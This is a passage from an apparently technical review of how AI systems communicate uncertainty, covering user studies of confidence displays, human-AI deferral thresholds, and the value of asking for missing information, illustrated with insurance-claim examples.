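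This result is a problem for anyone who wants to display honest probabilities, because people followed deliberately wrong numbers most closely. But people can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly. At a 30% chance of rain, a couple might sensibly move an outdoor wedding indoors, while someone planning a picnic wouldn't. An employee who compares an adjusted number with their own accuracy, or uses it to estimate the insurer's losses, will get the wrong answer. People who keep seeing outcomes may learn what the numbers really mean, and the adjustment would then mislead them.

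In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how well people learn this. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's choice of the more numerous colour and its confidence score. They judged whether the choice was right and were then told the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could use only the confidence score to judge. The AI was right half the time, and its scores followed one of four patterns.

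| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence so well that by the end they did as well as the group with the standard scores. In the group with reversed scores, 44% of participants never learned to use them, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ignored the scores instead of reading them backwards.

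This suggests that calibration matters less than developers often assume, as long as any bias is steady and people find out quickly when the system was wrong. Both conditions are hard to meet. An employee may wait months to learn whether a claim was valid. The scores in the experiment also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and an ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of trials correctly. By contrast, the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave estimates that separated successes from failures only a little better than chance. People can learn to correct for inflated scores with practice, but neither practice nor recalibration can add information that the scores lack.

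### Probabilities compared with explanations

Cohen and colleagues also compared showing people probabilities with giving them other kinds of help. In one experiment, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles, and the AI was right on six of the ten. People with no help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer and its probability for every option got 60.5% right. This was the highest score of any group, but it was not significantly higher than the scores of people who saw the answer alone or with an explanation.

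The researchers then applied a mechanical rule to the responses of the group that saw probabilities. The rule used the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy to 69.5%. They devised the rule after the experiment, so the figure may be too high, but it suggests the probabilities contained more useful information than people got from them.

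In another experiment, 80 people answered ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was again right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the probability of every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
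| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's probabilities did worse than if they had copied its answer every time. Only those who read its explanations did better than the AI. Apparently many of them checked its arguments line by line against the logic questions, which they couldn't have done with a probability. Explanations didn't help in the puzzle experiments, perhaps because it is harder to compare a description in words with a pattern of shapes, so the result for logic questions may not apply to other tasks.

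The LSAT result supports one part of the case for stating what is unknown, which is that people judge an answer better when they get something they can check. But the result is about explanations, which aren't statements of what is unknown.

### The argument for showing what is unknown

Suppose the assistant displays 70% for "pay", and the employee has a photograph that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is invalid. If the assistant has already taken the photograph into account, the probability is still 70% and the insurer should pay. If it hasn't, and nothing else in the file already implied what the photograph shows, the odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 9. The probability falls to 44%, and the insurer should refuse. The employee can't tell from the number alone whether the assistant has taken the photograph into account, but could tell from a note that the assistant has no photographs.

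Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is a safe guide for users who have no information beyond the model's. Users who do have other information can do worse by trusting the probability than by trusting their own judgment. In the extreme case, the user's information reveals the answer and the model's inputs reveal nothing about it. Hullman and colleagues note that organizations often want a person involved because they expect that person to have information the model lacks, for example from talking to a patient whose record was given to the model.

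Their ideal remedy is a prediction that is correct given both the model's information and the user's. An insurer could produce one only by recording what its employees know, which is difficult if they learned it from a phone call. It is easier to tell employees what information the model lacks. An employee who reads "no plumber's report" can see where to look, or recognize that the report is already on their desk.

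*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys what systems can tell people to help them decide whether to accept a recommendation. It separates the probability that an answer is correct from an estimate of how much the system doesn't know, and reports that earlier studies called both "confidence". By its account, Zhang and colleagues displayed how often the system had been right on similar cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) displayed how closely the current case resembled the examples the system had learned from, and concluded that "confidence" improved trust calibration.

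That second display shows one kind of missing knowledge, the system's limited experience with similar cases, but not which fact is missing from this one. Cancro and colleagues think it should take priority over a probability. They advise treating even a high confidence score as useless if a case is unlike anything in the training data.

### Doubt about parts of an answer

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful, so developers have tried attaching scores to smaller pieces. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a chatbot's prepared answers, half of which were wrong. They could also open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty scores or shading, and another saw a single score for the whole answer.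 A third saw a diagram of the chatbot's reasoning with a score for each step. The last saw the text with improbable words shaded red.

Shading the words made people agree with the chatbot more often, on 73.0% of questions instead of 67.4%. Agreement rose almost as much when the chatbot was wrong (from about 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from about 83% to 89%), so the shading did not help people judge when to trust it.

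Scores on the reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw them opened fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues think the scores steered people away from independent checks. But the searches people gave up seem to have been mostly ones they didn't need. People who saw the scores searched on 34% of questions when the chatbot was wrong, which matches the other group's overall rate, and on only 16% when it was right.

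If so, it didn't improve their answers. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The scores on whole answers and on reasoning steps did make people less confident in their own answers. This may be an improvement, since average confidence was above 4 out of 5 in the group without scores.

This experiment isn't evidence against the missing-knowledge definition, because all three displays showed versions of the probability of error, at increasingly fine levels of detail. The scores for the reasoning steps came from asking the model how uncertain it was about each one. The shading was based on how improbable each word was, which, like token entropy, depends partly on phrasing. None of the displays identified a source that would settle the matter or showed that the chatbot didn't know the patient's age. The experiment shows that marking where an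 answer is doubtful doesn't reliably help people who don't know what the doubt is about.

### When the user has the missing piece

Poelitz and colleagues come closer to testing the argument. In their task, a person sees a pattern and tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place, and the AI chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces that the person can't see. If the person asks for "the pink spiral" and there are two, only the person knows which one they meant. Models rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5 did so on 16.7% of instructions and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

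The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from this task and asked whether they would accept the AI's move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time. Five groups saw the same moves but were given different information. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the rates in the other columns, of how often people accepted a right move or declined a wrong one.

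| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| The same, with doubt added when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |
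| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped them considerably, although it contained no probability and didn't make the AI sound any less sure. It made the AI's assumptions clear, so people could compare them with what they alone knew, even if the AI hadn't detected that it lacked any information. An insurance assistant could do the same by writing "I have assumed that the pipe burst on 3 May" beside its answer.

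Expressions of doubt reduced wrong acceptances further when the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which no working system could do. A working system could instead use the entropy of the AI's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant. This method flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones as doubtful. It was hardly better than flagging moves at random, since 69% of the flagged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of the right moves it flagged fell from 87% to 49%.

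The entropy failed because, when there were look-alike pieces, the model often became nearly as sure of the wrong piece as it would be of the right one, instead of spreading its probability across them. Poelitz and colleagues found that adding look-alikes raised errors sharply but barely changed the stated uncertainty. A description of the chosen piece is still useful when the AI is confidently wrong.

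People only said what they would do in these exchanges, and a live partner might behave differently. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) is a field study of 51 gig drivers in four US cities who had their own money at stake. The drivers received a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some saw one average for the week, and others saw an average for each day. Two other groups saw a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings, and one of these was also told that the figures described an average driver.

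Drivers who saw the plain range initially trusted the tool more than those who saw a weekly average (4.18 against 3.34 out of 5), but the cautious wording removed this advantage. Over the following week, drivers who saw the cautious wording or daily figures relied on the tool more than those who saw the weekly average. The estimated chance that a driver would maintain or increase their use from one day to the next was about 59% in each of these two groups and 32% with the weekly average. These differences are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers counted drivers who dropped out as no longer relying on the tool. They still illustrate Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, because the group with the lowest trust during the week had one of the highest rates of reliance.

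The ranges showed how much earnings varied, which is mostly chance from a driver's point of view. They didn't show what information the tool lacked, which was what the drivers raised in interviews. One made deliveries by bicycle in his free time and felt that the estimates didn't reflect this. Two thought the figures left out bonuses and tips, but both were included. Another, in an earlier interview, wanted to know how recent the data were and whether they came from her city. A sentence or two about what the estimates did and didn't take into account would have answered all of them, and the cyclist could have adjusted the estimates himself.

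None of these experiments compares the two kinds of message directly. To do so, researchers would have to give everyone the same cases, show some people a probability, some a named gap and some both, and vary whether they could fill the gap. On claims like A the named gap should make no difference, since nobody can learn more. On claims like B it should help employees who have the plumber's report or can phone for it, and do little for the others. For now, the case for naming gaps rests on the argument about private information and on indirect evidence like the described puzzle pieces.

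### Judging trust by results

Most of these studies count reliance as good when people accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Hullman and colleagues object that a person can reason perfectly and still fail this test, as when a doctor correctly judges from a photograph that melanoma is the most probable diagnosis but the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

Suppose the assistant is perfectly calibrated and 90% confident in each of 100 claims, while the employee alone would be right on 70% of them and has no way to learn more. The employee's best policy is to accept all 100 answers. Ten will be wrong, and all ten count as over-reliance by the usual measure. An employee who rejected 20 answers at random would, on average, catch two errors and appear better at spotting bad advice, but would also reject 18 correct answers.

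Hullman and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and minimizes expected loss. Here that decision-maker would be right 90% of the time, so an employee who is right on 90 of 100 claims has made no mistakes of judgement, and one who is right on 82 has got eight fewer right than the benchmark. The comparison also accounts for some errors being more serious than others. Results are still fair evidence for comparing two displays over many identical cases, since luck affects both groups alike, but they are poor evidence about whether one person was right to trust one answer.

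Whether it is a mistake to rely on a confidence score can depend on how much feedback a person has had. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with reversed scores were right on only 42% of the first ten trials, worse than a coin toss, because they assumed that a confident AI was more likely to be right. That assumption was sensible before they had seen any results, but no longer sensible after dozens of corrections.

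The right amount of trust also depends on the definition of uncertainty. If uncertainty is the probability of error, an employee trusts the assistant correctly on claims A and B by expecting it to be right 70% of the time, and accepting either answer is equally reasonable. If uncertainty is missing knowledge that someone could obtain, accepting A is reasonable, but accepting B without phoning the plumber is not, even if the answer turns out to be right. Hullman and colleagues' benchmark can include this difference because it allows gathering more information, with a penalty for doing so, as one of the possible actions. An employee who skips a quick phone call about B accepts a 30% chance of an error that the call would have prevented.

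The two definitions lead to different judgments of the people in the puzzle experiment who saw only the AI's original messages. They put the chance of a right move at 78% on average, when it was 36%, so they trusted the AI far too much if trust should match the probability of success. But nothing in the messages distinguished the good moves from the bad. If trust should reflect what they knew and could find out, their clearest mistake was that they usually accepted the move when they knew they couldn't see the board and could have asked the AI to explain or verify its choice.

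## Sending cases to people when the probability of error is high

Employees who check every one of an assistant's answers save little time, so many organizations let a system decide most cases alone and pass the rest to people. Researchers call this handoff deferral. The simplest rule is to defer a case whenever the system's confidence falls below a threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

The IBM researcher C. K. Chow worked out the best rule of this kind in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A system should decline to answer when the probability of its most probable answer is below a threshold. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for declining, the system should decline whenever its probability of error is above c.

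An insurer also has to allow for its reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer errs with probability h. If the assistant answers alone with confidence p, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If a reviewer decides instead, the insurer pays c for the review and expects to lose hL from the reviewer's mistakes. It should therefore defer if

(1 − p)L > c + hL

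Dividing by L gives the threshold for the error probability:

1 − p > c/L + h

With L = 100, c = 10 and h = 0.10, the threshold is 0.20, and reviewing any claim has an expected cost of 20. The expected cost of letting the assistant decide is 30 each for claims A and B, so both go to an employee. For claim C it is only 5, so the assistant decides it.

The threshold falls as errors become more expensive, but never below h, the reviewers' error rate. Even if a mistake cost $1 million, sending claim C to these reviewers would make the decision worse on average, because they err 10% of the time and the assistant errs 5% of the time. The threshold rises as reviews become more expensive. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies from case to case. If a file with 60 receipts cost $25 to review, the threshold for that claim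 would be 0.35.

The rule only requires the system's probabilities to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system that must be 80% sure before it answers will answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

### From a staffing limit to a cut-off

Managers often have a better idea of how many cases their staff can handle than of what an error costs. They can rank the cases by confidence and send staff those with the lowest confidence, up to the number they can handle.

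Suppose the assistant is calibrated and gets 1,000 claims a week. Its confidence is 95% on 600 of them, 85% on 250 and 70% on 150. Reviews and errors cost the same as before, and reviewers err on 10% of whatever claims they review.

| Claims sent to people | Error rate among automated claims | Expected errors in total | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 112.5 | 11,250 |
| The 150 at 70% | 7.9% | 82.5 | 9,750 |
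| The 400 at 85% or below | 5.0% | 70 | 11,000 |
| All 1,000 | – | 100 | 20,000 |

The second row gives the cut-off for an insurer with time for 150 reviews, and the error rate to expect among the unreviewed claims. Hiring more reviewers would not pay, because reviewing the 250 claims at 85% would cost 2,500 and prevent 12.5 errors, worth 1,250. Reviewing every claim would produce more errors than reviewing 400.

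The insurer can fill in this table before it knows how any claim turned out. Chow's paper gives the general result that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases the system declines at each threshold. This is a strong practical argument for the error-probability definition, since the insurer could not use a list of missing documents to estimate how many mistakes to expect.

The calculation assumes calibrated confidence. Where confidence is not calibrated, an organization can set the cut-off from past outcomes, as Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did for 16 AI agents that audit hospital records. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence on 750 cases. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. No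 clinician reviewed the deferred cases, so the researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of them right. The accuracy of agent and clinicians together is then

(share automated × accuracy on those cases) + (share reviewed × 0.90)

To pass, the combination had to be at least 76% accurate, with a margin for sampling error. The table shows four of the agents. The second and third columns come from the first half of the cases and the others from the second half.

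| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Share sent to clinicians | Estimated accuracy with review | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone. GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review and still ended up less accurate, because its confidence levels separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2's accuracy was just above 76%, but 375 cases were too few to rule out a true accuracy as low as 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels, and no cut-off between them was good enough.

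A threshold chosen to fit past outcomes can also perform worse on new cases. The researchers therefore aimed five points above the target when choosing thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds met the target with this margin, and only 46% without it.

### A dial between accuracy and workload

In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) use conformal prediction to control the workload. This method turns a system's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. Developers choose an error setting, α, and use cases with known answers to work out how probable an answer must be to enter the set, so that the set contains the right answer at least 1 − α of the time. If the set has exactly one answer, the system gives it. If it has several, the system sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart.

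A smaller α produces larger sets, which sends more cases to experts. If there are only two possible answers, this amounts to a confidence threshold. Suppose an answer needs a probability of at least 20% to enter the set. Claim A's set then contains both "pay" (70%) and "refuse" (30%), so a person decides. Claim C's set contains only one answer, so the assistant decides.

When α is already high, raising it further can increase the experts' workload instead of reducing it. With one common way of building the sets, a large α requires such a high probability that no answer qualifies. If the requirement were 80%, for example, claim A's set would be empty, and Bary and colleagues send cases with empty sets to the expert who is most accurate overall.

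On photographs of everyday objects, one image classifier alone was right 91.7% of the time, and the best human labeller was right 99.0% of the time. Together they reached 99.2%, with people handling 49% of the photographs. On images of skin lesions, the classifier and the best of nine simulated experts were each right about 81% of the time. The combination was right 89.6% of the time and deferred 39% of cases. Because the experts were simulated, this result is weak evidence about real dermatologists.

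The error rate among automated cases can also differ from the error setting, α. Suppose α is 10% and half of all cases get a set containing every possible answer. Those sets always include the right answer, so all the errors could fall in the automated half, where the error rate would be 20%. An insurer using this method would still need past outcomes to estimate that rate.

### Where the reviewer does better

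A single average for h treats reviewers as equally good at every claim. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, drops this assumption. Developers collect cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's answer, then train a system to estimate where the reviewer does better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that when reviews are free, the ideal rule is to defer if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model.

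If reviews have a cost, the earlier formula still works with a separate h for each case. Suppose employees err on 5% of water-damage claims and 40% of jewellery claims. If c/L is 0.10, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.50. An assistant with a 30% chance of being wrong on a claim of either type should send the water-damage claim to an employee and decide the jewellery claim itself.

The difference matters most when reviewers are short of time. Suppose an employee can take only one of two claims.

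| Claim | Assistant's chance of being right | Employee's chance of being right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| E | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

Ranking by confidence sends D to the employee, for an average of 1.35 right answers out of two. Sending E gives 1.55.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this for people or AI systems that must each take a fixed share of the cases. The best policy subtracts a fixed amount, called a shadow price, from each one's probability of being right, and assigns the case to whichever has the highest result. Each person or system has their own shadow price, which is the same for every case and reflects how scarce their time is. It plays the same role as c/L in the threshold formula. If reviewers were equally accurate on every case,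 this policy would pick the same cases as a ranking by confidence.

Wu and colleagues also built a version that learns who is good at what as results come in. They tested it on medical images, bank customers, multiple-choice questions and noisy photographs. For the photographs, one human labeller shared the work with an image classifier. The method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. When two classifiers split the medical images equally, its error rate was roughly 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that learned from all the outcomes in advance and had no limits on shares. But random assignment is easy to beat, and the main comparisons did not include sending people the cases where the model was least confident. The method also received the right answer immediately after each case, which rarely happens in insurance.

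Learning to defer can need a lot of data. For the skin images, the methods that Bary and colleagues used for comparison needed 8,000 labels from each expert, while their own needed 840. These methods also typically need retraining when staff change. But the best of them deferred only 15% of cases, compared with 39% for Bary and colleagues' method, and reached 89.2% accuracy with the same type of classifier. It deferred fewer cases partly because extra training had made its classifier more accurate.

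Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system choosing who decides must distinguish cases finely enough to find the ones where the reviewer is better, a requirement that more data doesn't remove. As the reviewer's expertise becomes more detailed, the system has to learn more of what the reviewer knows, until there may be little need for the reviewer.

If the reviewer has information the system can't see, the system generally can't find the right cases to send. Suppose the assistant is right on 70% of a group of claims that look alike in the file. The employee has spoken to half of the customers and is always right about their claims, but guesses on the rest and is right half the time. The employee's average is 75%, so if reviews cost nothing, the assistant should defer every claim. Deferring only the claims of customers the employee has spoken to would raise accuracy to 85%, but the assistant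 can't identify those claims from the files.

### Reviewers who get tired

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how many cases they have already handled. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If the accuracy of an insurer's employees fell by the same 12 points during a shift, h would rise from 0.10 to 0.22 and the threshold from 0.20 to 0.32, so claims A and B would go to an employee at the start of the shift but stay with the assistant by the end.

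The researchers trained a system that counts the cases a reviewer has handled and uses that count when deciding whether to send the reviewer another. It also keeps the reviewer's share of the work within set limits. The simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse. The table compares the system with the best of four earlier methods on photographs in 100 categories. Each score is the accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work, from all human to all automated.

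| Reviewer's fatigue | Fatigue-aware system | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The advantage grew with fatigue. When fatigue set in rapidly, the reviewer's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, but a method that ignored this decline kept sending them work.

These results show how much it helps to know about fatigue if fatigue follows the assumed curve, but not how much a hospital would gain. Even the test based on the mammogram study applied its curve to simulated reviewers of colon tissue. The simulation also assumes that nobody recovers during a session and that every case is equally tiring, although deferred cases are usually the hard ones. A simple limit on cases per shift needs none of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading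 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A threshold catches only errors made with low confidence. If a forged plumber's report makes the assistant 99% sure that it should pay, no practical threshold will send the claim to an employee.

Overconfidence is common in AI agents and makes such errors more frequent. An insurer can use past outcomes to adjust the cut-off for a steady bias, but no cut-off can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same stated confidence. In the hospital audits, Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

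The insurer may not notice these errors unless employees also review a random sample of the automated claims. In a sample of 60 claims answered with 95% confidence, about three answers should be wrong. If the employees find twelve errors, the assistant is overconfident.

The opposite failure is to send people hard cases on which they can do no better than the assistant. An employee who receives claim A has the same complete file the assistant had. If employees also err on 30% of such claims, a review has an expected cost of 10 + 30 = 40, compared with 30 for leaving the claim alone. The average of h = 0.10 does not show this because it includes easy claims. The experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had the same problem.

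An insurer should therefore measure h on the claims it defers. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that deferred audits may be harder than average, and calculate how accurate the clinicians would have to be for each agent to pass. The clinicians would need to get 67.7% of the deferred cases right for Sonnet 5 to pass, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If they got 75% right instead of the assumed 90%, only Sonnet 5 would pass.

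## Asking for missing information before acting

A confidence threshold treats claims A and B alike because it ignores what an employee could find out. An insurer can do better by estimating, before anyone picks up the phone, how much an answer would reduce its expected loss. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information:

value of information = lowest expected loss now − average lowest expected loss after the answer

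The engineer Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966. He argued that Shannon's theory couldn't show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because it covers probabilities but not consequences.

If an error costs 100, a document that settles claim B is worth 30, and one that settles claim C is worth 5. Most documents don't fully settle a claim. Suppose the document missing from claim B is a plumber's report, and plumbers identify the cause correctly nine times in ten. The table breaks down the insurer's expected loss by the report's possible findings.

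| Decision | Report says "covered" | Report says "not covered" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Refuse | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Whichever is better after reading the report | 3 | 7 | 10 |

For example, the 27 is 100 times the 30% chance that the claim is invalid times the 90% chance that, if it is invalid, the report would show that it is. Reading the report first lowers the expected loss from 30 to 10, so the report is worth 20.

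The same report would be worth nothing on claim C if the assistant already recommends paying. Even if the plumber wrote "not covered", the claim would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so the insurer would still pay.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A bettor might know one probability that a horse will win given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and many others. On the theory Ayer was criticizing, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are correct. Torsell (2024) shows in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the puzzle was older. Keynes, for instance, called a version of it "highly perplexing" in 1921.

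I. J. Good answered Ayer in a 1967 note by proving that people who minimize expected loss never expect to do worse by getting free information before they choose. They expect to do better if the information might change their choice.

The table for claim B contains the whole proof. An insurer that decides now has to pick one row and accept both of its entries. An insurer that waits can pick the smaller entry in each column, and the sum of those can't be larger than the total of any row. If g(k, j) is the expected loss from action j in the cases where answer k arrives, weighted by how probable that answer is, then

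Σₖ minⱼ g(k, j) ≤ minⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the answer, as with the plumber's report on claim C.

Others had reached similar results before Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell found another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of her examples, a card drawn from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and knows that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Hosiasson wanted to explain why 1/5 is a better guide to action than 3/13, although each is correct given the evidence it is based on.

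Good applied the theorem to evidence people already have by counting a check of their own records as an observation. The assistant should therefore read the whole file before anyone pays for a phone call.

### When free information can hurt

Skyrms sets out several assumptions that the theorem depends on. One is that asking doesn't change the facts or the available actions. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, using up the match. An insurer faces a similar problem when an inspector has to tear out a ceiling to find a leak.

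*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They would enjoy the novel more, but not if they first read a summary that names the villain. One could reply that the summary isn't free, because reading it takes away the suspense. In the case of the ceiling, an insurer can likewise count the damage as part of the cost of the inspection.

The theorem also assumes that a choice isn't evidence about facts that are already fixed, which can fail, as in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose she offers to let you look inside the closed box before you choose, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. Evidential decision theory values an action partly by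 what it indicates about the world, and its followers would refuse to look. If they looked, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, so looking would be a sign that the closed box was empty.

A more practical assumption is that people will draw the right conclusion from the answer and act on it. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option. Ordinary people can also use information poorly. In experiments by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. An insurer should therefore estimate a document's value from how well its employees actually decide with it.

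A customer's hesitation on the phone might make an employee more doubtful without establishing any particular fact. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the answer is uncertain in this way, if people's present credences equal the average of the credences they expect to have afterwards.

The case for gathering free evidence before acting can fail for people who represent thin evidence with a range of probabilities, as Kyburg did. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) examines decision theories for such people and favors those that permit them to turn down free evidence over those that require them to.

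### Three claims and four policies

Asking a person usually involves some loss, so the practical rule is to ask when doing so is expected to reduce the loss from errors by more than that amount. The table applies this rule to the three claims, counting an error as a loss of 100 and a consultation as a loss of 10. Consulting someone about A leaves the error probability at 0.30 because the file is already complete. For B and C, the person obtains the missing document, and the error probability falls to zero.

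| Claim | Expected loss if the assistant acts | Expected loss if it consults a person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 + 30 = 40 | Act |
| B | 30 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Consult |
| C | 5 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Act |

The next table compares four policies, first for these three claims and then for a batch of 100 claims in which 10 are like A, 10 are like B and 80 are like C.

| Policy | Consults on | Expected loss, three claims | Expected loss, 100 claims |
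|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | None | 65 | 1,000 |
| Consult if confidence is below 80% | A and B | 55 | 900 |
| Consult if someone can learn something | B and C | 50 | 1,200 |
| Consult if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the cost | B | 45 | 800 |

The policy based only on confidence wastes money on A, while the one based only on missing knowledge wastes it on C and, in the larger batch, does worse than never asking. The best policy needs both the probability of error and an estimate of how much someone can reduce it.

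The error probability limits how much any answer can be worth. The insurer should pay no more than 5 for information about claim C, however much is missing from its file. If a consultation cost less than 5, the insurer should ask about both B and C.

Chow's threshold gives the same result if the insurer adjusts it for what the reviewer can find out about each claim. If the reviewer's error rate is 0.30 on A and zero on B and C, the thresholds are 0.40 for A and 0.10 for B and C. Only B's error probability is above its threshold. The confidence-based policy goes wrong because it applies the same threshold to every claim.

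Overconfidence makes an assistant ask too few questions. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will think a document that would settle the matter is worth 5 when it is worth 40, and so refuse to pay 10 for it.

An assistant can also undervalue questions by considering them one at a time. Suppose a claim is valid only if the dates on two invoices match. The insurer might learn nothing from either date alone, but both together would settle the claim. An assistant that considered only how useful each invoice would be on its own would request neither.

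### Agents that ask about incomplete requests

An AI agent needs a way to estimate what it could learn by asking. The two-figure agents Matsnev tested did this by rating their doubt about the request from 0 (nothing left open) to 1 (critical details missing). They had to ask at a rating of 0.5, which meant that the user probably had an unstated preference.

Matsnev compared these agents with two versions that gave a single confidence score, one with its earlier scores in view and one without, in tests where half of the requests lacked a detail. On the household tasks, the two-figure agents' average F1 was 0.68, 36% higher than that of the version with its earlier scores in view and 73% higher than that of the version without them.

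The gain over the first version came from noticing missing information more often. On average, the two-figure agents asked for it in 70% of the incomplete household requests, compared with 34% for agents with the basic single score. They were no more accurate about when to ask, since about 71% of the tasks in which they asked were incomplete, compared with 72% for the single-score agents.

Only 45% of the shopping tasks in which the two-figure agents asked questions were incomplete, whereas asking at random would have given about 50%. Some of the questions about unaltered requests may have been sensible, because even these requests can leave out something a real customer cares about.

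F1 doesn't show which agent an organization should prefer, because it doesn't account for how much harm mistakes and questions do. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp had similar F1 scores on the household tasks (0.64 and 0.72). But in 100 such tasks, GPT-5.1 would ask in about 26 and overlook 26 gaps, while DeepSeek would ask in about 79 and overlook four. DeepSeek would ask in 53 more tasks to catch 22 more gaps, which is worthwhile only if overlooking a gap does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as asking a question.

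The best threshold also varied between models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 caught only 4% of the incomplete household requests, but DeepSeek's F1 rose to 0.88. The same rating evidently means different things from different models, so a developer would have to set the threshold separately for each one.
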